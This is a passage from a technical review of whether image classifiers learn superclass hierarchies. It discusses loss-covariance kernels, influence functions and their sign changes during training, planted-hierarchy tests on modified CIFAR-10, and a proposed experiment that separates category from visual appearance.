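The maximum possible lift is small near the top of the tree, so low values there don't mean that the broad groups are weak. Two random ImageNet pictures fall into the same one of the three large superclasses about 44% of the time, so even perfect neighbours would have a lift of only 2.3. At a depth where random pairs match 1% of the time, lift could reach 100. Each value therefore needs to be compared with the maximum at its depth. Dogs may also account for much of the higher lift for deep classes, because WordNet has many dog breeds at deep levels and they look alike.

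Dividing by the rate for random pairs has the same purpose as a size-matched random grouping, and the same weakness. Neighbours could share a category simply because they look alike. In the examples that Adam and colleagues show, highly correlated pictures sometimes share a category, but others share a circular shape, the angle of a line, a white background or a cluttered room. Pictures of dark brown dogs are correlated with other pictures of dark brown dogs. The network may well use the same weights for such pictures, but that doesn't show that it has learned a superclass.

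They tested only one visual property separately, which was colour. They grouped the pictures by average colour and calculated lift for these groups too. At γ = 100, neighbours tended to share a colour. As γ increased, colour lift fell, WordNet category lift rose sharply, and the correlations among animals followed WordNet distance more closely. In flat directions, γ = 100 allows changes of about 0.1 per weight, compared with 0.016 at the main analysis's γ = 4,000, so the kernel seems to reveal different structure at different scales.

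The main result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of γ, because the kernel changed little once γ exceeded 900 to 1,500. However, choosing γ for the best match with WordNet would build part of the result into the test. It would be better to choose γ by a different criterion, such as how quickly the estimates settle, and then report the match with WordNet.

Pictures can cluster in the kernel for reasons unrelated to what they show. In another experiment, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training pictures wrong labels and trained the network until it had learned them. The network had to memorise these pictures, and this shared trait set them apart in their own cluster. Their losses varied about twice as much as those of other pictures (2.14 against 1.11).

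#### The sequence across checkpoints

Adam and colleagues also computed the kernel at five points in training. The table describes what they saw on the maps:

| Training step | Structure visible on the map |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost none, apart from a few outliers |
| 710 | a weak gradient from animals to objects |
| 1,388 | first clear clusters, including dogs |
| 3,290 | many separate subgroups |
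| 5,298 | stable groups that resemble WordNet |

Coarse-to-fine learning predicts this order, and the evidence doesn't rely on accuracy, so the arithmetic of coarse accuracy can't explain it. But the researchers judged the order by eye and did not calculate lift at each checkpoint. The maps also make large groups easier to see. With 10,000 pictures and 1,000 classes, each class has only about ten pictures, while there are more than a thousand pictures of dogs. The same weak correlation might be visible among many dogs but not among a few musical instruments. Measuring lift at every checkpoint, for groups of similar size at different depths, would be a stronger test.

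### From covariance to influence

The kernel only records correlations, but they have a precise link to the effect of changing the training data. An influence function measures how the loss on one example would change if another example had slightly more weight in training. In the classical version, it is

−*g*₂ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*₁,

where *g*₁ is the gradient for the example that gains weight, *g*₂ is the gradient for the other one, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This formula requires *H* to have an inverse. In a singular model it usually doesn't, because the loss is flat in some directions.

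Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by considering a distribution of weights instead of a single setting. If an example gains a small extra weight ε, the probability of each copy of the network changes by a factor of about 1 − ε times the copy's loss on that example. Copies that do well on it become more common. The average loss on the other example therefore changes by

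−ε × covariance of the two losses.

In the table of four copies, the husky and malamute have a covariance of 0.013, so giving the husky 10% more weight would lower the average loss on the malamute by about 0.0013. A positive covariance means that giving one example more weight lowers the loss on the other, and a negative covariance means that it raises the loss.

Kreer and colleagues tested these influence predictions by retraining small ResNets on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and comparing the resulting losses with the predicted ones. Their method did about as well as the best approximation to classical influence functions and better than a plain comparison of gradients. The results were weaker in language models, probably because sampling is harder there.

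For image classifiers, loss covariance helps predict the effect of removing training pictures, but it doesn't identify which weights two pictures share. These experiments also did not test predictions about superclasses.

### When a dog helps a sparrow and then hurts it

Influence functions usually measure an example's influence on a trained network, but that influence can change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this change in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, using a two-layer linear network like that of Saxe and colleagues, with a hierarchy built into the targets. The network learned 15 properties for eight items, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow, a penguin and a pine.

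While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on the dog helped it with the sparrow and hurt it with the pine. When it began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog started to hurt it with the sparrow. Training on the dog helped with the cat for longer, until the network had to tell the two apart. The harm peaked at about the time the corresponding branches formed in the hidden layer.

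We can see why with the earlier network of four items, the canary, salmon, oak and rose. Each item has its own input unit, so a training step on the canary affects the salmon only through the second layer of weights. For a small step, the fall in the salmon's loss is proportional to

(similarity of their errors) × (similarity of their hidden representations),

where both similarities are dot products, and an error is the target minus the current output. Using the learning curves from before, we get these values (positive numbers mean that the step on the canary helps):

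| Time | Effect of the canary on the salmon | Effect of the canary on the oak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5τ | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2τ | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 2.5τ | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| 3τ | −0.34 | −0.03 |
| 3.5τ | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| 5τ | −0.04 | 0.00 |

At first, the canary and the salmon have similar errors because the network hasn't yet learned that either can grow or move. Correcting the error for one also corrects it for the other. By 3.5τ, the network has learned most of what animals share and represents the two in nearly the same way. The remaining errors are opposite, because the score for "can fly" is too low for the canary and too high for the salmon. Raising the canary's score now raises the salmon's too, which increases the salmon's error. This effect disappears as the network learns to separate the two and the errors shrink.

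Training on the canary starts to raise the loss on the oak earlier than it raises the loss on the salmon. The effect is greatest at about 2.3τ for the oak and 3.4τ for the salmon, in both cases well before the mode that separates that item from the canary reaches half its strength. This fits Lee and colleagues' observation that peaks occur when the network begins to learn a new level of the hierarchy.

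#### Retraining without the dog

Lee and colleagues checked the measured influences by removing one item, retraining the network and recording how the losses on the other items changed over time. The retraining curves had a similar shape to the measured influences, with the same changes of sign. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the settings for their sampling method partly by how well its results matched the retraining curves. But their mathematical derivation for the linear network gave similar curves without those settings, so the changes of sign are hard to doubt.

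Another experiment removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped most. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier. The same example can therefore have opposite effects at different times, which a single influence score for all of training would hide. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also finds that timing matters in larger models trained on ordered data, where examples from the early and late stages affect the final model most.

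#### Phase transitions as an explanation

Lee and colleagues predicted these changes from singular learning theory before turning to the linear network. In the theory, learning is a competition between solutions with different losses and complexities. With *n* training examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is now the average loss and λ measures complexity, roughly half the number of parameters the solution effectively uses. Suppose one solution separates only animals from plants, with an average loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5. Another also separates mammals from birds, with a loss of 0.08 and a λ of 20. The simpler solution wins until there are about 6,600 examples, and then the more detailed one takes over. The theory calls this change a phase transition.

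Near a transition, copies of the network are divided between the two solutions. This adds a term to the covariance of two losses:

π(1 − π) × (difference in the first loss) × (difference in the second loss),

where π is the share of copies in one solution and each difference is between the average losses under the two solutions. If the losses on the dog and the sparrow are 0.4 and 0.2 lower under the detailed solution, the term is 0.02 when the copies are evenly split and 0.004 when 95% of them are in one solution. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of the transition.

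However, this explanation seems to predict the wrong sign. If separating mammals from birds lowers the loss on both the dog and the sparrow, the extra term is positive, so the dog's helpful effect should peak, but Lee and colleagues observed a peak in its harmful effect. This doesn't refute the theory, because other parts of the covariance can also change during a transition and could outweigh this term. Still, the opposite errors in the linear network explain the result more directly. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory describes Bayesian learning and that its connection to gradient descent is incomplete.

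### Could a change of sign reveal superclasses in a classifier?

A change from helping to hurting would be an attractive test for a hierarchy. In the linear network, training on one animal hurts another most when the network represents them alike but still has to separate them. Measuring this effect requires no taxonomy. The order of the changes also reveals the tree, since training on the canary starts to hurt the oak before it starts to hurt the salmon. A similarity score at the end of training can't show this order, particularly if the hierarchy has already faded.

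But the change of sign in the linear network depends on targets that contain shared properties. With one-hot labels, classes compete from the start, because a training step that raises the "dolphin" score on a picture of a dolphin also tends to raise that score on pictures of deer. As with the huskies and malamutes earlier, training on dolphins lowers the loss on deer only if the benefit from their shared features outweighs this competition.

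In the earlier linear network with dolphins, deer, ships and tractors, trained with cross-entropy, the help and harm nearly cancel once the mode for animals versus vehicles starts to grow, but the harm is slightly larger. Training on the dolphin therefore hurts the deer even while the network is learning what they have in common. It helps the ship, whose shared feature is the exact opposite of the dolphin's. The pattern of Lee and colleagues is therefore not guaranteed when the hierarchy comes only from the inputs. Networks with more layers have more shared weights below the last layer, which should make early help more likely.

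Linear networks may be a poor guide here. In *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, He and Su (2019) measured how much a training step on one example changes the prediction for another. On two artificial datasets, the effect in ReLU networks declined steadily with the distance between the examples (correlations of −0.97 and −0.92), but the correlations were much weaker in linear networks (−0.48 and −0.14). Training on a dolphin should therefore change the prediction for a ship less in a real classifier than in the linear example.

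The best evidence that signs can change without a hierarchy in the targets comes from language models, which learn to predict one correct next token (a word or part of a word). In the Pythia models that Lee and colleagues examined, opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, then began to hurt each other as the models learned to distinguish them. However, an average over a category can hide differences within it. In the smallest model, opening and closing brackets of the same type sometimes helped each other later in training.

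No published study appears to have tested for these changes of sign between superclass members in an image classifier trained on fine labels. Fort and colleagues came closest to such a test, but the lasting alignment they found within superclasses doesn't support a general switch from help to harm. However, they averaged over many pairs, which could hide a few that changed sign. They published tables for all pairs of classes at network accuracies of 2%, 5%, 35% and 60%, so comparing individual pairs across these stages would be an easy first step.

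He and Su tested the reverse case, in which networks learn from broad labels and the groups to be found are finer. They trained networks to separate two broad groups from CIFAR-10, such as mammals and vehicles, and grouped the pictures by how strongly a training step on one picture changed the prediction for another. This could divide the mammals into cats and dogs, although the networks never received those labels. It worked better with weights that had already learned the broad task than with random ones. Effects between pictures can reveal groups that the labels leave out, but the measure ignored whether a step improved or worsened the prediction for the other picture.

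Adam and colleagues already have most of the data a direct test would need, with signed kernel entries from five points in the training of an ImageNet classifier. At each checkpoint, one could average the correlations between different classes in the same superclass and compare the result with that for random groups of the same sizes. Pairs that look alike but belong to different superclasses, such as fur coats and dogs, would be another useful control. If their correlations changed sign in the same way as those between two dog breeds, the test would be detecting shared visual features rather than WordNet superclasses.

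## Checking the tests on hierarchies planted in the data

If a test finds no match between a network and WordNet, the network may have no hierarchy, a different one, or one that the test missed. We can't tell which from ImageNet, because nobody knows what hierarchy a network trained on it should have. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a hierarchy into the data, as Zhao and colleagues did with their artificial languages and Lee and colleagues did with their eight animals and plants. On the animals and plants dataset, sampling, retraining and a stabilised version of the classical influence formula all gave similar patterns.

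Testing on data with no hierarchy is just as useful, because it measures how often a test reports a hierarchy that isn't there. For example, we can draw each class centre independently from the same normal distribution. In 512 dimensions, the distances between the centres then typically differ by only about 3%, so any superclasses a test reports are spurious.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations of layer, distance measure and merging rule, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the combinations are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Horta and colleagues reported the best score from many such combinations. Repeating the whole search on data without a hierarchy would show how good the best score can get by luck.

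### Splitting each class in two

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu planted a very simple hierarchy in CIFAR-10. They randomly split each of the ten classes into two labels, so about half of the cats became "cat 1" and the rest "cat 2". Each original class is a hidden superclass with two fine labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on the resulting 20-class dataset, which they call Fine CIFAR-10.

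For each pair of labels, they calculated the average squared distance between the last-layer representations of the two labels' pictures. Early in training, the representations formed 10 clusters instead of 20. By the end, the network had moved the two halves of each class further apart, but the halves were still closer to each other than to other classes.

So a network can group labels that it is trained to separate, and some of this grouping can last until the end of training. But the two halves of a class differ only in the quirks of individual pictures. The network can only tell "cat 1" from "cat 2" by memorising which label each training picture received, and this doesn't help with new pictures. In Pirovano and colleagues' terms, the within-superclass loss can't fall below ln 2, or 0.69, without memorisation. Almost any network that learns to recognise cats before it memorises thousands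 of random labels would show the same order.

A test for superclasses should therefore at least work on Fine CIFAR-10. A test that misses the ten original classes early in training is probably useless, but one that detects them may still miss a superclass whose members look different. The experiment also doesn't show that a network would group cats with dogs, because cats and dogs differ in ways the network can learn and apply to new pictures.

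### Merging pairs of classes

In the reverse experiment, Coarse CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes into five labels: planes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. By the usual measures, a ResNet-18 trained on these labels had undergone neural collapse, with one cluster per label. If the collapse had been complete, the network's representation of a plane would have been as close to that of a dog as to that of another plane.

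In fact, pictures from the same original class moved together earlier in training and were still closer to each other at the end. The difference was small compared with the distances between labels, but it was enough to recover the original classes. The procedure had four steps:

1. For each merged label, compress the representations of its training pictures to two dimensions with t-SNE, a mapping method that, like UMAP, tries to keep similar pictures together.
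2. Split each of the five maps into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres.
3. Treat the ten clusters as labels and train a linear classifier on the original, uncompressed representations.
4. Measure its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, using whichever matching of clusters to class names gives the best result.

The accuracy was above 93%, about the same as that of a linear probe trained on the true labels or a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes from the start. If the clusters had cut across the original classes, the classifier would have been right only about half the time. The result is more convincing than the two-dimensional plots from the CIFAR-100 experiment, because exaggerated gaps alone wouldn't make the clusters match the true classes.

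The structure was still there after 1,000 epochs, so near-zero measures of collapse don't rule out a hierarchy in the remaining variation. However, the procedure requires knowing that each label contains two classes. The merged classes were also unusually easy to separate, because four of the five pairs combine an animal with a vehicle, while random pairing would give fewer than three such pairs on average. Still, the researchers saw the same general pattern when they paired the classes at random.

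The results also depend on the architecture. A DenseNet gave results similar to the ResNet's, but a VGG network showed no sign of the original classes at any stage examined. A test that works on one architecture can therefore give a negative result on another trained on the same data, and here the reason seems to be the network itself.

#### What theory says about merged classes

Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version of this experiment. The inputs come from four clusters in *d* dimensions, with normally distributed noise of variance κ² in each dimension. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and all have length τ. Two clusters are labelled +1 and the other two −1.

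The network has one hidden layer, with an activation function that is cubic near zero and linear further out. Its output *f* is the sum of the hidden activations. Gradient descent trains the hidden layer's weights from small random values, using the loss −*yf*/2, where *y* is the label. Under certain conditions, the representations of two inputs from the same cluster are very probably much closer than those of two inputs from different clusters with the same label.

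This result is weaker than it may appear, because it proves only that training on merged labels doesn't erase the separation between clusters, not that training creates it. The conditions require τ to be much larger than κ√*d*, the typical length of the noise, so the clusters are already far apart in the inputs. The detailed version of the theorem even covers the network before its first training step. The conditions are also extreme, and one requires 8κ√*d*/τ to be at most 1/8. In the researchers' example, κ is 1 and τ is *d*^0.52, which satisfies this only if *d* is above about 10^90.

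*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves nearly the opposite for quite similar data. The hidden neurons of its ReLU network learn roughly the average of all cluster centres that share a label, so they respond about equally to each of those clusters and can't tell them apart. If every cluster has its own label, the network can learn a separate feature for each one. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves that neurons also specialise in single clusters when the output depends on a different direction of the input in each cluster. Theory therefore gives no general answer on whether merged classes stay separate, which makes the VGG result less surprising.

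### Why related classes are harder to separate

Merging unrelated classes doesn't show what happens when the classes under one label resemble one another. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) studied this on a larger scale. They used groups of ImageNet classes from *BREEDS*, the hierarchy that Santurkar and colleagues rebuilt around visual characteristics. One dataset had 13 superclasses, including birds, furniture and wheeled vehicles, with four fine classes in each. A shuffled version assigned the same 52 classes to 13 groups at random.

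They trained networks on the 13 labels, clustered the validation pictures within each label, and compared the clusters with the fine classes. Both a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 separated the fine classes much better when the groups were random. The difference was usually largest near the end of the network. A second dataset, of only animals, gave the same result.

With the natural superclasses, the clusters contained little information about the fine classes. In a VGG-16, naming each cluster after its most common class gave the correct class for about 37% of the pictures. Four random clusters of 50 pictures would score about 31%, because the most common class in a cluster usually makes up more than a quarter of the cluster by chance.

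Hong and colleagues' theory suggests why. Once a shared feature, such as wings, is enough to classify the training pictures, training does little to teach the network what distinguishes one bird from another. A random group of a bird, a chair, a truck and a shirt has no such feature, so the network has to learn to recognise each member separately. This takes more learning, and the ResNet-50 was less accurate on the random groups (88.3%) than on the natural ones (92.2%).

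A simulation by Yang and colleagues shows the effect of similarity more directly. They generated eight clusters with a noise variance of 1 and merged them in pairs. In half of the pairs, the cluster centres were independent, with a variance of 4 in each dimension. In the other half, the centres were scattered around a common point with an adjustable variance. They divided the average squared distance between the two clusters in a pair by the average squared distance within a cluster. A ratio of 1 means that the network doesn't separate the two clusters. The ratio for the similar pairs was clearly above 1 only when the two centres in a pair were far enough apart.

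The ratio in the raw inputs is a better baseline than 1. It is 1 + 4, or 5, for the independent pairs, and 1.5 for similar pairs whose centres have a variance of 0.5. A network with a ratio of 3 would therefore have reduced the separation in the independent pairs but increased it in the similar ones.

Nguyen and Kornblith also found two practical problems for anyone testing a detector. In the VGG-16, the fine classes were clearest in the first of the three fully connected layers, not the last. This may partly explain why the VGG network in the CIFAR-10 experiment seemed to have no hidden classes, since the researchers examined only its last layer. The clusters also varied greatly between training runs, even though they matched the fine classes about equally well each time. With random groups, the clusters in the late layers were much more consistent. A detector should therefore find a planted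 hierarchy in several runs.

The shared features that make two kinds of bird hard to separate under one label should also lead a network to group them when each has its own label. But birds share both a category and an appearance, so we can't tell from these experiments which of the two a network groups by.

### Crossing category with appearance

Separating the two explanations requires pictures in which category and appearance conflict. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built simple pictures of this kind by combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours in every possible way. A linear probe could read colour perfectly from a late layer of an untrained AlexNet or ResNet-50. Shape was harder to read, and texture was hardest. When two of these features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks favoured the one that was easier to read before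 training.

Realistic versions are now possible too. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) used an image generator to make 64 pictures of animals and then replace only the animals' body surfaces, which gave 1,600 combinations of shape, texture, pattern and imaging conditions. Four people checked the pictures, and 1,103 passed.

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected an image network to a language model and trained only the connection, using questions about specific things such as parrots. The combined system could then recognise birds in new pictures, although that training never linked a picture to the word "bird". This still worked when the researchers swapped pictures among birds, so that "cardinal" went with pictures of eagles. When they matched the names with unrelated pictures, performance fell to chance.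 The system therefore needed visual similarity even though its language model had already learned the taxonomy from text. Because of that prior learning, the result doesn't show what fine labels alone can teach.

No published experiment appears to cross category with appearance and then follow a classifier through training on fine labels. Zeman and colleagues came close, using pictures of animals and objects with matched shapes, but they tested networks that had already been trained. Their study also shows that the crossing needs checking, because people's ratings of category and shape still correlated at 0.48 in the smaller set of pictures, and the researchers had to correct for the overlap.

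#### A design with 16 classes

A decisive version could use 16 classes of generated pictures, four for each combination of category and surface:

| | Furry surface | Metallic surface |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | dog, deer, bear, rabbit | horse, cat, goat, fox |
| Artefacts | chair, teapot, lamp, shoe | truck, guitar, bucket, clock |

Every horse is metallic and every chair is furry, while pose, lighting and background vary independently of the class. A second dataset would swap the surfaces, so the results don't depend on particular shapes. The network trains only on the 16 one-hot labels.

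Category and surface each divide the classes into two groups of eight. There are also 648 ways to form two groups of eight that take two classes from every cell of the table. These groupings have the right sizes but are unrelated to both category and surface, so they measure false alarms. Accuracy under each grouping then reveals what the network has learned:

| What the network has learned | Fine classes | Category | Surface | Unrelated grouping |
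|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Surface only | 12.5% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Category only | 12.5% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Some fine classes, with evenly spread mistakes | 12.5% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Category and surface, but not the fine classes | 25% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

All three groupings should improve together if superclasses come first only because of the arithmetic of coarse accuracy. But if networks learn the strongest shared visual feature first, the groupings should improve in order of how strongly they show in the pictures. Suppose the part of the class means shared by classes with the same surface has strength 1, the part shared by classes in the same category has strength 0.5, and the part private to each class has strength 1. The earlier linear theory then predicts that the network learns half of the surface distinction by 0.95τ and half of the category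 distinction by 1.88τ.

We can then gradually make fur and metal look more alike. If the visual explanation is right, the order should reverse once the surface signal is weaker than the category signal. We should measure both signals in raw pixels and in an untrained copy of the network, since a trained network would already reflect the preference we want to explain. If the network learned category first even when surface was clearly the stronger signal by these measures, simple visual similarity could not fully explain the order.

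The distances between class means provide a separate test. With the same strengths, the linear theory predicts these distances in the hidden layer:

| Pair of classes | What they share | Distance at 1.4τ | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse and cat | category and surface | 0.06 | 1.41 |
| horse and truck | surface | 0.25 | 1.52 |
| horse and dog | category | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| horse and chair | neither | 1.03 | 1.76 |

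If networks grouped by category instead, the horse would be closer to the dog than to the truck. Complete neural collapse would make all four distances equal. The predicted difference between the truck and the dog is fourfold early in training but only about 10% at the end, so a test on the last checkpoint could easily miss it.

Distance and learning order may also give different results. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to classify the colour, texture and shape of the same objects. The networks learned colour most easily and shape most slowly. Colour accounted for most of the variation in the representations of plain convolutional networks, but shape did in ResNets. A ResNet could therefore learn surface first and still represent the horse as closer to the dog. The experiment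 should include both measures and more than one architecture.

Photographs don't allow this kind of crossing, but researchers can still build a visual control. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* describes how to group pictures without a taxonomy, by finding the direction along which another network's representations of them vary most and splitting the pictures at the median. Assigning whole classes this way, using a network trained without labels, would provide the control that the ImageNet experiments lacked.

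Even if the 16-class experiment clearly favored category, it would not prove that the network groups by meaning, because horses and dogs share legs, eyes and a body plan. A stricter version would add animals that share few visible features with the others, such as starfish. If an animal shared no visible features with the horse, nothing in the pixels or the one-hot labels would connect the two. So if a network reliably grouped them, the experimenters must have missed a visual feature that the two animals share.
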